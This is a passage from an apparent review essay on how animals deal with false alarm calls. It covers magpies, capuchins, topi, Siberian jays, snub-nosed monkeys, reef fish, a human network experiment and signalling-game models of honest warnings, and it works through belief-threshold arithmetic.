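A threshold of 50% also seems too high for a potentially deadly predator, because it would mean that responding does half as much harm to the listener as ignoring a real danger. The magpies also stopped looking around, which does little harm and should be the last response to go. If looking does a tenth as much harm as taking precautions and L is 20 times c, a listener that starts at 9 and 1 should keep looking through about 1,700 false alarms.

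A shorter starting record would speed up the drop from 90%, but to get below 5% within ten false alarms, a listener would have to give all its past experience of the caller less weight than a single new alarm. That seems implausible for a magpie listening to a member of its own group.

Part of the explanation may be that the calls came so close together. Eight calls in four minutes could amount to one false alarm about one snake, and a magpie that has looked and found nothing has little reason to keep looking. Marmots can call hundreds of times over tens of minutes at a single danger, so a marmot that counted every call as a separate warning would badly misjudge the caller's reliability. But close timing does not explain why magpies still treated the two callers differently ten minutes later, or why babblers responded less by the third repetition of a drongo alarm when the calls were 20 minutes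 apart.

Animals may also give recent alarms more weight than old ones, which is sensible if callers change. Suppose the latest alarm counts for 30% of the estimate and everything before it for 70%. An estimate that starts at 90% falls to 63% after one false alarm, 44% after two and below 5% after nine. High stakes still slow the loss of trust, but they raise the number of false alarms it takes from two to nine, instead of from nine to 171.

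This rule fits the squirrels and magpies better than a plain count does, even with a 5% threshold. The fit is loose, because the researchers did not measure the listeners' thresholds or what they believed about the callers beforehand. A more direct test would compare how many false alarms it takes before listeners ignore a call about a deadly predator with how many it takes for a call about a minor nuisance. Under either rule, it should take more for the predator call.

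### How a caller could regain trust

When the stakes are high, one true alarm can restore a listener's trust. After 171 false alarms, the listener's record is 9 true and 172 false, which puts its estimate just under the 5% threshold for responding. One true alarm raises the estimate to 5.5%, so the listener should start responding again. A listener that instead gives the latest alarm 30% of the weight would raise its estimate from about 4% to 33% after one true alarm.

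But this works only if the listener finds out that the alarm was true. A listener that no longer looks up when a caller gives the alarm may never see the predator, so its judgment of that caller stops changing. If the caller has become honest, the listener goes on ignoring true warnings. Misplaced trust is easier to correct, because a listener that still responds can look around and see that there is no predator.

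An animal that dives into its burrow at every alarm may also fail to learn which callers are reliable, because it may not see whether there was a predator. Marmots that look around after a doubtful call lose feeding time, but they can find out whether the caller was right. A listener that has stopped trusting a caller can still learn something about it by checking its calls occasionally. If the caller has become honest, a listener that checks one call in ten at random will ignore nine true alarms on average before discovering the change.

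It might also learn by spotting the predator itself or by noticing that other animals are running. If the listener gradually forgets old false alarms, a caller can also regain trust just by staying quiet. That helps a caller that used to make honest mistakes, but it also lets a deceiver wait until its false alarms work again.

None of the four experiments followed the false alarms with a run of true ones, so they do not show how quickly a discredited caller would regain listeners' trust. The magpie results are only weak evidence that trust returns with time. The eighth false alarm had no visible effect on the magpies, but ten minutes later they did not completely ignore the same caller. A longer test could pair the discredited caller's alarms with the snake and count the calls needed before the listener responds fully again.

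An animal has to respond to some false alarms before it learns which callers are reliable, and Cunha and Griesser point out that this can put it at a disadvantage. Siberian jays reduce this disadvantage by taking into account whether the caller belongs to their group.

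## Capuchins, topi antelopes and Siberian jays: how situation and relationship affect belief

A listener can judge a warning without knowing how honest the caller has been before. The situation may make a false alarm likely, as when several monkeys want the same food, and the listener's relationship with the caller may suggest whether the caller has anything to gain by lying. Capuchin monkeys seem to use the situation, and Siberian jays the relationship. Female topi antelopes hear false alarms in a situation that is easy to recognise, yet they appear to respond to them.

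### Capuchins: false alarms beside contested food

Tufted capuchins are South American monkeys that live in strictly ranked groups, where high-ranking monkeys can keep the rest away from food. A capuchin that sees a wild cat or a snake gives a call known as a hiccup, usually two or more in quick succession if the danger is serious. Others may then run higher into the trees.

*Monkeys crying wolf?* (Wheeler, 2009) tested whether capuchins also use hiccups to get food. In Iguazú National Park in Argentina, Wheeler hung wooden platforms from branches, put pieces of banana on them, and watched one or two monkeys at a time until the food was gone. In 321 of these experiments, the observed monkeys gave 60 urgent bouts of hiccups. Possible threats prompted 4, another 15 followed another monkey's alarm, 16 followed aggression, and 25 had no apparent cause.

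Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of those 25 calls. The caller was within 2 metres of a platform with food on 20 occasions, although callers spent only about 43% of their time that close. Most callers also gave more false alarms when the food was on one to three platforms than when it was on four to six. High-ranking monkeys can monopolise food more easily when it is on fewer platforms. Contrary to one prediction, the monkeys did not call more when there was less food.

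Ten of the 25 false alarms made at least one neighbour flee, and the caller probably got more food in seven of those cases. Four times it entered a platform that others had just left, and three times it stayed on a platform while others jumped off. In the other three cases, the alarm fooled some listeners, but at least one monkey stayed on the platform and the caller could not get in.

If we leave out replies and calls provoked by aggression, 4 of 29 alarms at the platforms had a possible threat as their cause, which makes q about 14%. Fleeing would then be worthwhile if ignoring a real predator did more than about seven times as much harm as leaving the food. With only four possible threats, this estimate is very rough.

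Capuchins may hiccup simply because they are stressed, without any aim, and a low-ranking monkey sitting next to food it can't reach is probably tense. Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014), in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys*, tested this by measuring traces of stress hormones in the monkeys' droppings. Callers' levels were no higher when they gave false alarms than when they did not. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues (2017), in *Feeling anxious?*, concluded that a capuchin has to be anxious to give a false alarm, but that anxiety alone does not explain who calls and when. Wheeler and colleagues think the most likely cognitive explanation is that callers have learned to associate calling with getting food, which is close to the feedback account of drongos.

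### Fleeing less, and looking instead

Listeners also behave differently near contested food. *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts* (Wheeler, 2010) compares reactions to 105 bouts of hiccups at the platforms with reactions to 44 bouts elsewhere, when the group was not competing for food. None of these bouts had an obvious cause. The observed monkey fled from 27% of bouts away from contested food but only 8% at the platforms. It looked around without fleeing about equally often, in 25% and 22% of bouts respectively. Wheeler counted only the first bout in each feeding experiment, so the difference was not simply due to monkeys tiring of repeated alarms during that experiment.

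Wheeler's explanation is that fleeing uses energy and gives up the monkey's place at the food, and looking does neither. The arithmetic on checking supports this. In the earlier example, the loss from looking was a tenth of the loss from taking precautions. Suppose the loss from leaving a platform full of bananas is five times the loss from those precautions, and nothing else changes. The share of true alarms above which the monkey should flee at once rises from 90% to 98%, but the share below which it should stop looking rises only from about one in 190 to one in 150.

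The share of monkeys that looked around, which includes every monkey that fled, also fell, from 52% to 30%, and the share that did neither rose from 48% to 71%. So the monkeys did not simply replace fleeing with looking. If a capuchin lost as little by looking as in the example, it would have little reason to stop. Perhaps it loses more when it is trying to grab banana before its neighbours do.

Distance from the caller may also matter. Monkeys fled on 2 of 30 occasions when they were on a platform, 4 of 17 when they were within 2 metres of one, and 2 of 54 when they were further away. Wheeler had expected those furthest away to flee most, since they had the least food to lose. But capuchins tend to notice ground predators only at very short range, so a real predator would probably be close to the caller. False callers are usually right beside a platform, so a monkey next to it would be in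 apparent danger and have little to lose by running, while one further off could safely ignore the call. This explanation fits the figures, but Wheeler proposed it after seeing them, and they include only eight escapes.

### Can capuchins hear the difference?

Differences in sound between true and false hiccups don't seem to explain why capuchins flee less near food. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) measured 28 features of hiccups from 163 bouts. Some callers had seen a predator or a model of one, some had just been attacked, and some had no apparent reason to call. A statistical procedure assigned 44% of the calls to the right group, compared with 33% by guessing. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual voices, the procedure got 37% right, which is no better than chance.

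They then played recordings to 24 capuchins that were not competing for food. Ten of the 12 that heard a true alarm reacted, as did 11 of the 12 that heard a false one. Seven monkeys fled from the false alarms and two from the true ones. That difference could be chance (P = 0.089), but monkeys that could tell the alarms apart would be expected to flee more often from the true ones.

So monkeys usually reacted to hiccups played back elsewhere, even though the hiccups had been recorded at the platforms, where monkeys mostly ignored them. This suggests that capuchins go by the situation, but the size of the effect is easy to overstate. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt compare the playbacks with live hiccups at the platforms, 71% of which monkeys ignored. It is fairer to compare that 71% with the 48% of live hiccups that capuchins ignored away from contested food. They ignored far fewer of the playbacks.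 One reason may be that the researchers watched for a reaction for 10 seconds after a playback began, but stopped watching 2 seconds after live calling ended.

The caller's record cannot be the whole explanation either. All the false alarms in the playbacks came from monkeys that gave false alarms near food, and 10 of the 12 came from low-ranking monkeys, yet other monkeys still reacted to the calls. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt say listeners may doubt low-ranking callers only where there is food to steal. That would be sensible, because low-ranking capuchins were often among the first to spot the model predators.

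### Why this may not be counter-deception

Biologists use "counter-deception" for behaviour that makes another animal's deception less successful. Capuchins have that effect when they flee less near food, but Wheeler and Hammerschmidt do not conclude that this is counter-deception, because they cannot tell how a capuchin interprets the call.

The belief threshold, c/L, shows why this is difficult. A capuchin at a platform may think that a hiccup is less likely to mean a predator there, which lowers its estimate of q. Or it may think a predator is just as likely as anywhere else but risk staying because leaving would mean losing food, which raises c. Both changes make it less likely to flee. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt would call only the first counter-deceptive, and suggest "counterdistractive" for the second. A simpler possibility is that a monkey absorbed in competing for food pays less attention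 to calls of every kind.

They suggest testing another alarm call, the bark, which capuchins give at birds of prey and are not known to use deceptively. If the monkeys also ignored barks at the platforms, the reason would be the food or the distraction. If they responded as usual, they would seem to have lost trust in hiccups specifically. The University of Kent's project page, *Proximate mechanisms underlying tactical deception and counter-deception in capuchin monkeys*, describes playbacks to settle the question as under way but gives no results.

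The answer would affect callers too. If capuchins distrust only hiccups near food, a low-ranking monkey could in principle switch calls, as drongos do, and use barks instead. If they discount every call while competing for food, switching wouldn't help the caller, and a real eagle would be more dangerous to all of them whenever the group fed on something worth fighting over.

### Topi: why females still respond

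Topi are medium-sized antelopes of the African savanna. In the mating season, males in Kenya's Masai Mara defend territories. A female is in heat for one day, during which she visits about ten territories and mates with about four males. *Male Topi Antelopes Alarm Snort Deceptively to Retain Females for Mating* (Bro-Jørgensen and Pangle, 2010) reports that when a female starts to leave their territory, some males stand in front of her with their ears pricked, stare in the direction she is heading, and give the snort that topi use for lions and other stalking predators.

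The researchers watched 73 females for 274 hours. Females in heat heard a false snort on 25% of their visits to a territory, and other females on fewer than 1%. The snorts usually began within a few minutes of a female's attempt to leave. In recordings from 21 males, true and false snorts did not differ in length or main frequency, but these measurements could have missed a difference in timing. *Rutting vocal display in male impala (Aepyceros melampus)* reports that in impala, a related antelope, single mating snorts and alarm snorts are hard to tell apart, but males space them quite differently.

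Playbacks suggest that any such difference doesn't matter much to topi. Bro-Jørgensen and Pangle played true snorts, false snorts and ordinary male grunts to 20 females each. Every female that heard a snort looked up, compared with 45% of those that heard a grunt. About 43% of those that heard a snort then walked away from the speaker, for 18 metres on average, with little difference between true and false snorts. A snorting male usually stands between the female and the edge of his territory, so walking away from him takes her back inside.

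Males mated 2.8 times on average between their first false snort and the female's departure. It is unclear how many of these matings the snorts caused, because the researchers didn't compare these females with ones that tried to leave while the male stayed silent. But in 10% of visits with false snorts, the male mated only after he began snorting.

In one test of what true snorts are for, the researchers had a person walk towards 20 lone males. All 20 snorted, so the true snort seems to be mainly a signal to the predator that the topi has seen it. If false snorts were mistakes, lone males should presumably make them too, but males gave them when females were visiting.

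This also means that honest snorting doesn't depend on females paying attention. A male gains by snorting at a lion even if every topi nearby ignores him, so there will always be true snorts for the false ones to resemble. Starlings likewise give true alarms that drongos imitate.

When a female in heat visited, males gave as many as nine false snorts for every true one. At that rate q is 10%, and a female should still respond if ignoring a predator is more than ten times as harmful as responding. Responding delays her a little and perhaps keeps her from better grazing or a better mate. Ignoring a real predator could kill her, and predators rather than food limit the number of topi in the area. Bro-Jørgensen concludes that "females are better off erring on the side of caution" (University of Liverpool, *Male antelopes deceive females to increase chances of mating*, 2010).

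That explains why females don't ignore snorts in general. It is less clear why they don't learn to doubt a snort from a male standing in their way on the one day he has a reason to lie. Capuchins also risk death by ignoring an alarm, yet they flee less near food. Topi may get too little practice. The capuchins found bananas at the same sites for at least 13 days in a row, and throughout the winter in part of the study. A female topi that visits ten territories and hears false snorts in a quarter of them has only two or three such visits to learn from. On other days, she hears few false snorts unless another female in heat is nearby.

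Females in heat may discount the snorts a little. The playbacks do not test this, because the researchers chose grazing females at random. Playing snorts to females that are in heat and about to leave would be a better test.

Other evidence from the Masai Mara suggests that listeners care more about whether a caller misses predators than about how often it calls needlessly. Meise, Franks and Bro-Jørgensen (2018), in *Multiple adaptive and non-adaptive processes determine responsiveness to heterospecific alarm calls*, carried out 2,433 playbacks to 12 species of herbivore, including topi. Animals raised their heads more often for species that consistently call at the listener's predators. The study detected no difference in response when the calling species also gave alarms at animals that do not threaten the listener. This support is limited because the effect of consistency appeared in only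 one of six measures of response, and because the irrelevant alarms were honest warnings about other species' predators.

### Siberian jays: trusting former group members

Siberian jays live in small groups, each with a breeding pair and up to five other birds. Each group shares a territory and the food its members have hidden there for winter. Neighbours sometimes intrude and give the call for a perched hawk when no hawk is there, which can get them food. Cunha and Griesser tested whether breeding birds in northern Sweden respond to this call differently depending on who gives it.

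They recorded the calls by showing breeders a stuffed sparrowhawk. Later they waited until a breeder was feeding alone on pig fat and played it 93 seconds of calls from a speaker 3 to 4 metres away. In the first experiment, each of 12 birds heard a former group member, from which it had been separated for two to five years, and a stranger from at least 6 kilometres away. The second experiment compared neighbours with strangers, using 28 pairs of neighbours that had never lived in the same group. The averages were:

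| What the bird heard | Left the food after | Came back after |
|---|---|---|
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds | 437 seconds |
| Stranger, first experiment | 9.2 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Neighbour | 20.1 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Stranger, second experiment | 15.2 seconds | 132 seconds |
| No calls | 45.1 seconds | 68 seconds |

The jays reacted almost instantly to former group members (in 0.3 seconds, presumably measured from the first call, since each recording began with three seconds of silence) and much more slowly to strangers. They did not reliably distinguish neighbours from strangers, although they meet their neighbours about once a day, so familiarity alone does not make them trust a caller. Neither kinship with a former group member nor how long the two had lived together made a detectable difference, but 12 birds is a small sample for finding one.

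Jays that heard a neighbour's call left the food after less than half the usual time (P = 0.005), so Cunha and Griesser's description of them as not responding to neighbours' calls seems too strong. The birds may have hurried their meal rather than abandoned it, which would be another partial response that loses them little. But the researchers measured feeding without calls in 2017, two years after the experiment with neighbours, and conditions may have changed. They also played no harmless sound for comparison, so the noise itself may have cut some meals short. The birds' return times after a neighbour's call did not differ reliably from normal.

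### How often would a neighbour have to be right?

Cunha and Griesser think it sensible for jays to ignore neighbours because so few of the neighbours' hawk calls are true. They estimate that deceptive calls occur about once every five days and encounters with a perched hawk about once every 8.5 months, which is roughly 52 deceptive calls for each hawk. If a neighbour gave one true call for every hawk, q would be 1 in 53, or about 1.9%. A jay should then ignore neighbours only if L/c is below about 50.

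This break-even figure is rough. The first rate counts false calls that observers noticed and the second counts meetings with hawks, so neither measures how many true calls jays hear from their neighbours. If neighbours warned of only half the hawks, the break-even would be about 105. Nobody has measured L or c for a jay either.

Ignoring neighbours altogether could be rash, judging by a rough guess at the stakes. After a former group member's call, jays stayed away from the food for about six minutes longer than usual. If ignoring a true call carries a 1% risk of death, ignoring neighbours would be better only if the bird's life were worth less than about 5,300 of these interruptions, or some 540 hours. A breeding jay's life is probably worth more than that. But the risk from a perched hawk may be well below 1%, and an intruder may take food that the jay needs to survive the winter. If the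 true figures are anywhere near the break-even point, leaving a little early is a reasonable compromise.

### What earns a jay's trust

Cunha and Griesser attribute the jays' trust to group members' dependence on one another. Members defend the same territory and live off the food in it, so a jay gains little by frightening another member of its group. This explanation fits current group members better than former ones. The former members in the experiment were breeding elsewhere and no longer shared anything with the listener, yet the listener still trusted them.

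This did no harm in the experiment because the two birds had never held adjacent territories. A former group member that moved in next door would have a neighbour's reasons to lie but still have a group member's credibility. Playing such a bird's calls would show whether jays trust past partners unconditionally or reconsider when the partner's interests change.

The experiments also don't show how jays recognise a trustworthy caller. Jays might remember individual voices, or sort callers into those they trust and those they don't. They might also respond to calls that resemble their own, since the hawk calls of birds that once lived together are more alike than those of neighbours or strangers. If jays go by resemblance, an outsider could deceive them by learning to imitate the group's calls. Imitation would be harder if jays remember individuals.

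In an earlier experiment that Cunha and Griesser cite, however, breeders feeding with juveniles left at once when they heard strangers' hawk alarms. Young jays learn about predators by watching adults, so a parent that stayed put might teach them to ignore real warnings. This may be why neighbours keep giving false alarms even though breeders on their own mostly ignore them.

### Snub-nosed monkeys: no sign of discounting by caller

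The golden snub-nosed monkeys at the maize plot are a counterexample to the general rule that listeners discount doubtful callers. Wang and colleagues expected the monkeys to respond less to adult females and juveniles, to callers from low-ranking family units, and to callers facing or inside the feeding area, because these callers seemed more likely to be after food. They found no reliable difference for any of these groups.

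The researchers also expected listeners to respond less when competition for food was intense, as capuchins do. Instead, the monkeys responded more often in winter, in bad weather and at the start of a meal. These extra responses may not have been escapes, because the researchers also counted any alarm call within five seconds as a response, and some of those calls may have been coincidences. With around 60 monkeys calling at the average rates, there would be a false alarm about every 50 seconds in winter and every 100 seconds in summer, so unrelated calls would fall within five seconds of each other about twice as often in winter.

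Only the time since the last false alarm clearly affected whether monkeys fled. The longer the gap, the more likely a call was to make at least one monkey flee. The monkeys therefore discounted alarms that came soon after a false one, whoever gave them.

Part of the contrast with capuchins comes from how the researchers measured escape. Wang and colleagues counted a false alarm as successful if any monkey fled, whereas Wheeler's 2010 study recorded whether one particular monkey did. By Wang and colleagues' standard, 40% of the capuchins' false alarms in Wheeler's 2009 study succeeded, even though an individual capuchin at the platforms fled from only 8%. Individual snub-nosed monkeys could be just as sceptical, and the figures for the whole band would not show it.

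The study also compared classes of caller, not individuals, so it does not rule out that monkeys learn to doubt particular neighbours. The difference in overall response rate between age and sex classes narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.053 against a cut-off of 0.05). If females from high-ranking and low-ranking units lie about equally often, a listener can learn little about a call's honesty from the caller's rank.

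Nearly half of the monkeys' calls were answers to another monkey's alarm, which may make scepticism harder. A monkey that hears alarms from several directions may take them as confirmation, even though the later callers may have repeated the first without seeing anything themselves.

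## Reef fish: stopping false alarms from spreading through a group

Coral reef fish of many species feed together on open patches of reef. When one bolts, its flight serves as the warning, and others may follow. Vervets and magpies learn which callers to ignore, but reef fish come and go so often that they have little chance to learn which neighbours are jumpy. Yet false alarms on the reef seldom spread far.

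### How one startled fish sets off a cascade

A fish that bolts bends sharply and accelerates away. To its neighbours, this sudden motion can look like something rushing at them. If a neighbour bolts in response, its motion is visible to fish that could not see the first one. By the third or fourth fish, the animals may be fleeing only from each other.

How far an alarm spreads depends on how many other fish flee in response to each fish that flees. Suppose five new fish see each flight, and each of them has a 10% chance of fleeing too. Each flight then causes an average of 0.5 more, and the average cascade involves two fish, including the first. If the chance rises to 18%, the average is ten fish. Above 20%, a cascade can spread through the whole group.

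Greater sensitivity would also spread true alarms faster, but it would spread false ones too. In *Social Discounting Enables Fast and Reliable Collective Escape*, Kilpatrick (2026) models a fish that adds up noisy evidence of danger and flees when the total reaches a threshold, θ. A lone fish takes an average of θ time units to detect a real attack and has an e^−θ chance of fleeing when there is none. Lowering θ from 3 to 2 cuts the average detection time by a third but raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 14%.

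Larger groups have more fish that can start a false alarm. If each of 20 fish independently has a 2.8% chance of fleeing when there is no threat, at least one will flee 43% of the time. True alarms spread more easily because, in a real attack, many fish have seen some sign of the predator themselves and are already close to fleeing when a neighbour does.

### False alarms on film

Fahimipour, Gil and colleagues (2023) mounted cameras above feeding areas in the lagoon of Mo'orea, French Polynesia, and left the fish undisturbed (*Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation*). In 42 half-hour recordings, fish bolted with no predator present about once every 7.7 minutes, or roughly 160 times in all. In most cases only one fish fled. False alarms did not spread to more fish when the fish were more crowded, although the amount of motion a fish could see varied more than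 tenfold.

The first fish often fled because another fish was charging at it, but the aggressor rarely threatened the fish that followed. The first flight was therefore neither a mistake nor a deception, and the fleeing fish had no obvious interest in whether its neighbours fled too. The reef recordings show how receivers limit false alarms, but they provide little evidence of how a deceiver would behave.

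### The rule that fits best

The researchers reconstructed what each fish could see, including how fast its neighbours loomed towards it or moved across its view. They then compared 11 rules for predicting which fish would bolt. In eight, the fish either adds up its neighbours' motion, responds to each neighbour separately, or attends only to the most threatening one. In two, it averages their motion. In the last, called response rescaling, it becomes less sensitive when there has just been a lot of motion.

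Response rescaling correctly classified about 80% of the fish in each of three groups: those that bolted first, those that followed and those that stayed. No other rule classified more than 62% of the followers correctly, according to the appendix to Fahimipour and colleagues' paper. The three figures for rescaling are similar partly because the researchers chose each rule's cut-off to balance them, but rescaling also clearly outperformed the other rules on measures that need no cut-off. However, it was the only rule with a memory, so a different rule with a memory might do as well.

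In a simple form, the rule is

drive = current motion / (γ + recent motion)

Here γ is a small constant that stops the drive from becoming very large in still water. The fish's chance of bolting in the next instant is 1/(1 + e^−(D + drive)), where D is a negative number representing its reluctance to flee.

In a simplified example that ignores chance and sets γ to 1, five fish are in a row, and each can see only the fish next to it bolt. A fish bolts when current motion reaches 6 without the adjustment, or when the drive reaches 3 with it. A bolting neighbour adds 9 units of motion.

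| Recent motion | Motion when one neighbour bolts | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quiet) | 10 | 10: bolts | 10/(1 + 1) = 5: bolts |
| 5 (busy) | 14 | 14: bolts | 14/(1 + 5) = 2.3: stays |

Without the adjustment, if the fish at one end bolts during a busy moment, all five flee, one after another. With it, the second fish stays, so only the first flees. In a quiet moment, all five flee with or without the adjustment. Fish with the adjustment can still respond when the patch is busy, but only to a bigger disturbance. For example, a fish whose neighbours on both sides bolt at once sees 23 units of motion, which gives a drive of 3.8, and it flees.

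Fahimipour and colleagues also simulated a fish surrounded by others that bolted at random. They compared rescaling with two standard models of contagion, in which a fish's chance of fleeing depends on either the number or the share of its neighbours that are fleeing. As random bolting became more common, the fish became almost certain to flee under both contagion models, but its chance of fleeing stayed low with rescaling.

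The fitted memory is far too short for the fish to learn from one false alarm to ignore the next. It fades with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, so less than 1% is left after half a second, whereas real false alarms were minutes apart. On the reef, the rule probably works mainly by making fish less sensitive while a patch is crowded or the fish in it are restless.

### Could a burst of false motion hide a real attack?

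The same adjustment could make fish miss a true alarm. In the example, a fish in a quiet patch follows a neighbour that bolts from a predator, but it stays put if something has just raised recent motion from 1 to 5. An agent could therefore make the group less responsive to a real attack by first creating a burst of false motion. The rule also doesn't depend on who made the motion, so one frantic fish would reduce the response to every neighbour's flight.

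Fahimipour and colleagues did not test this inference from the rule. Their recordings covered only false alarms, and their simulations contained no predator. They showed that the rule suppresses false alarms, but not how many real attacks it would cause fish to miss.

If the memory is as short as the fitted model suggests, a predator would have to attack during the false motion or within a fraction of a second after it stopped. That would be hard to arrange, though the predator might benefit by chance if it struck while other fish were chasing each other.

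*Reef fish escape responses selectively match predator attack speeds* (Neven, Faber and Martin, 2026) is probably the closest field test. On reefs in Curaçao, the researchers used a tablet to show fish a black disc that expanded at varying speeds to imitate an approaching predator. They repeated this every 90 seconds for about an hour and found no consistent decline in response. But 90 seconds is 900 times the fitted time constant, and the disc imitated a direct threat rather than a neighbour's flight. A better test would show fish a burst of their neighbours' motion and then a simulated attack, with a gap of a tenth of a second in some trials and several seconds in others.

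Repeated alarms can also make fish less responsive over much longer periods. *Attenuation and recovery of an avoidance response to a chemical antipredator cue* cites experiments in which fish were exposed to chemical alarm cues twice a day. Chub responded less after 14 days and dace after 10. This is ordinary habituation, a different process from the reef fish's rapid adjustment, and because it is slower, it would give a deceiver much more time to act.

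### What a still neighbour tells a fish

Fish could also limit false alarms by paying attention to neighbours that don't flee. In Kilpatrick's model, each moment that a neighbour stays put counts as evidence that there is no danger. A single flight after a long calm is then less likely to push a fish over its threshold. Each fish can therefore have a lower threshold. With strong discounting, a group of 20 detects an attack in 0.95 units of time, compared with 1.77 for a group that ignores stillness and has the same rate of false alarms.

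Kilpatrick fitted the model to field data on sulphur mollies, small fish that dive in waves when birds attack. The shoals dived after 72% of 177 attacks by kiskadees and after 32% of 81 harmless flybys. Larger shoals responded to more of the attacks but not to more of the flybys, as the model predicts, though the difference between the two trends could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12).

The model also shows how calm neighbours could be dangerous. It measures how much a fish discounts its own evidence of an attack when its neighbours stay still. At 0 the fish ignores their stillness, at 1 their stillness completely cancels its own evidence, and above 1 a group under attack would tend not to flee at all. Kilpatrick's estimate for the mollies is 0.95, while a fish that weighed its neighbours' behaviour correctly would reach about 0.57 at most. If the estimate is right, the mollies are very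 close to the point where their neighbours' stillness outweighs what they see. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on an indirect calculation of how many fish were effectively keeping watch.

A fish that stays put for some other reason would then give false reassurance. *Parasite infection disrupts escape behaviours in fish shoals* notes that many parasites weaken their hosts' flight response, which helps the parasites reach their next host, and that unresponsive animals can interrupt the spread of alarms. The parasite may therefore benefit when an infected fish fails to flee, but this does not show that it also benefits from the effect on the fish's neighbours.

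### False reassurance in human networks

People can reassure each other explicitly. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) describes an experiment in which 2,480 people played a 75-second online game in 108 groups of 10 to 60. Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 to evacuate. In half the games a disaster struck at the end, and anyone who had not evacuated lost everything. Everyone else received an extra 10 cents for each other player who had chosen correctly. One player in each group knew in advance whether the disaster was coming. Players could communicate only by sending "safe" or "danger" signals to their four neighbours in the network.

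Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and whether a signal was true made no detectable difference to its speed. False reassurance therefore spread faster than true warnings. In groups of 20 facing a disaster, about 40% of players were signalling "safe" within ten seconds. A danger signal had more effect on the person who saw it than a safe signal did, but danger signals were far less common. Some players later explained that they had taken a lack of news to mean they were safe, and had then signalled "safe" to others.

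When there was no disaster, players in networks correctly stayed more often than people playing alone. In most types of network, they also stayed more often when there was a disaster. Overall accuracy still improved, reaching 63% in one type of 20-person network, compared with 52% for people playing alone. But accuracy is a poor measure when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In 20-person groups hit by a disaster, players earned an average of 47 cents, but would have earned $2.90 if everyone had evacuated.

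As with the fish, social information made players respond less to danger, whether or not it was real. But a molly that stays still is at least watching for birds, so its stillness carries some information, while most players who signalled "safe" knew nothing. A player could mistake repetition for confirmation, as could a monkey hearing alarms from several directions.

The stakes may explain part of the result. Evacuating cost $1, and ignoring a real disaster lost a player $2 plus any bonus. In a group of 20, the belief threshold was therefore between 26% and 50%, much higher than the 5% in the earlier predator example. Shirado and colleagues think people could evacuate more readily if the potential damage were more serious. Nobody in the game was paid to mislead, but a saboteur would probably have found it easier to make people stay than to make them leave.

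### Does predation make fish rely more on others?

In *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026) found that guppies from lines selected by predation relied less on each other in a feeding task than guppies from control lines. The selected lines were bred for three generations from fish that had survived a live predator, while fish in the control lines could see and smell a predator but were safe from it. The researchers had expected predation to favour more reliance on others. Even unreliable alarms are worth heeding when the stakes are high.

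The researchers tested 50 females from the next generation, none of which had met a predator. Each watched a video of another guppy taking food from under a black or a blue disc, then had to learn which colour of disc had food under it in its own tank. For some fish, the guppy in the video chose the wrong colour. Among control fish that learned the task, those shown the wrong colour needed 1.8 times as many trials as those shown the correct one. In the predation lines, the colour shown made no reliable difference.

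Vila-Pouca and colleagues suggest that predation may have favoured fish that recover quickly from false information, since false alarms should be more common where predators are. The predation lines may instead have paid less attention to the video. The fish's first choices do little to distinguish these explanations, because neither line showed a reliable tendency to copy the demonstrator at first, and only 38 fish learned the task.

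The result doesn't contradict the belief threshold, because a guppy that chose the wrong disc lost little more than time. The same fish might still flee at once if a neighbour bolted. To test whether predation makes fish trust alarms more or just makes them quicker to stop trusting false ones, researchers could show both lines videos of a bolting guppy, followed sometimes by a model predator and sometimes by nothing.

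## Signalling games: whether an honest warning has to be costly

Listeners can limit the damage from false alarms by remembering who gave them, judging the situation or reacting less strongly. Callers may also have reasons not to lie. Biologists and economists study those reasons with signalling games, mathematical models in which one party knows something and sends a signal, and another decides how to act on it. Honest signals do not always have to be costly, although for decades the leading view in biology was that they do. Costs still matter, because a caller has little reason to be honest if it can lie at no cost whenever it wants something.

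### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train impresses peahens because it is a burden, and a male that survives with it must be in good condition. Zahavi called such traits handicaps and later extended the idea to all animal signals. In their critical review *The Handicap Principle* (2019), Penn and Számadó quote the rule from a book Zahavi co-wrote: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". They object that this does not explain why a male in poor condition couldn't carry the same burden.

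In 1990, Alan Grafen modelled how cost could keep signals honest. In his model, each male has a quality between 0.2 and 0.8, and his chance of survival is that number raised to the power of his signal's size. Each extra unit of signal therefore leaves the best males with 80% of their previous chance of surviving and the worst with only 20%. Better males can bear the risk of bigger signals, so females can judge a male's quality by the size of his signal.

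Grafen concluded that Zahavi was right. Penn and Számadó disagree. They point out that males in Grafen's model stay honest because an extra unit of signal costs a weak male more than a strong one. The total cost does not matter, and nothing in the model favours waste. They think the model supports a separate idea that Zahavi published in 1977, that males adjust their signals to what they can bear.

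The original principle also fits warnings badly. The most obvious cost of an alarm call is that a predator may hear it. A caller giving a false alarm usually has no predator nearby, so this cost falls mainly on honest callers and can't deter dishonest ones, however large it is.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith reduced the problem to a very small game in 1991. He named it after the Elizabethan poet who, dying of a wound, supposedly gave his water to another man. The players are usually a parent with some food and a chick that may or may not need it. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, give the payoffs, which in slightly different letters are:

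- A chick that gets the food has a fitness of 1. Without it, a needy chick has 1 − a and a healthy one 1 − b, where a is larger than b.
- A parent that keeps the food has a fitness of 1, and one that gives it away has 1 − d.
- Begging costs the chick s.
- Each player also counts the other's fitness, multiplied by their relatedness, r.

The parent does best by feeding only needy chicks if d lies between rb and ra. A healthy chick would gain b from the food but lose rd through the harm to its parent, so it stays quiet if s is at least b − rd. A needy chick would gain a from the food, so it begs if s is no more than a − rd.

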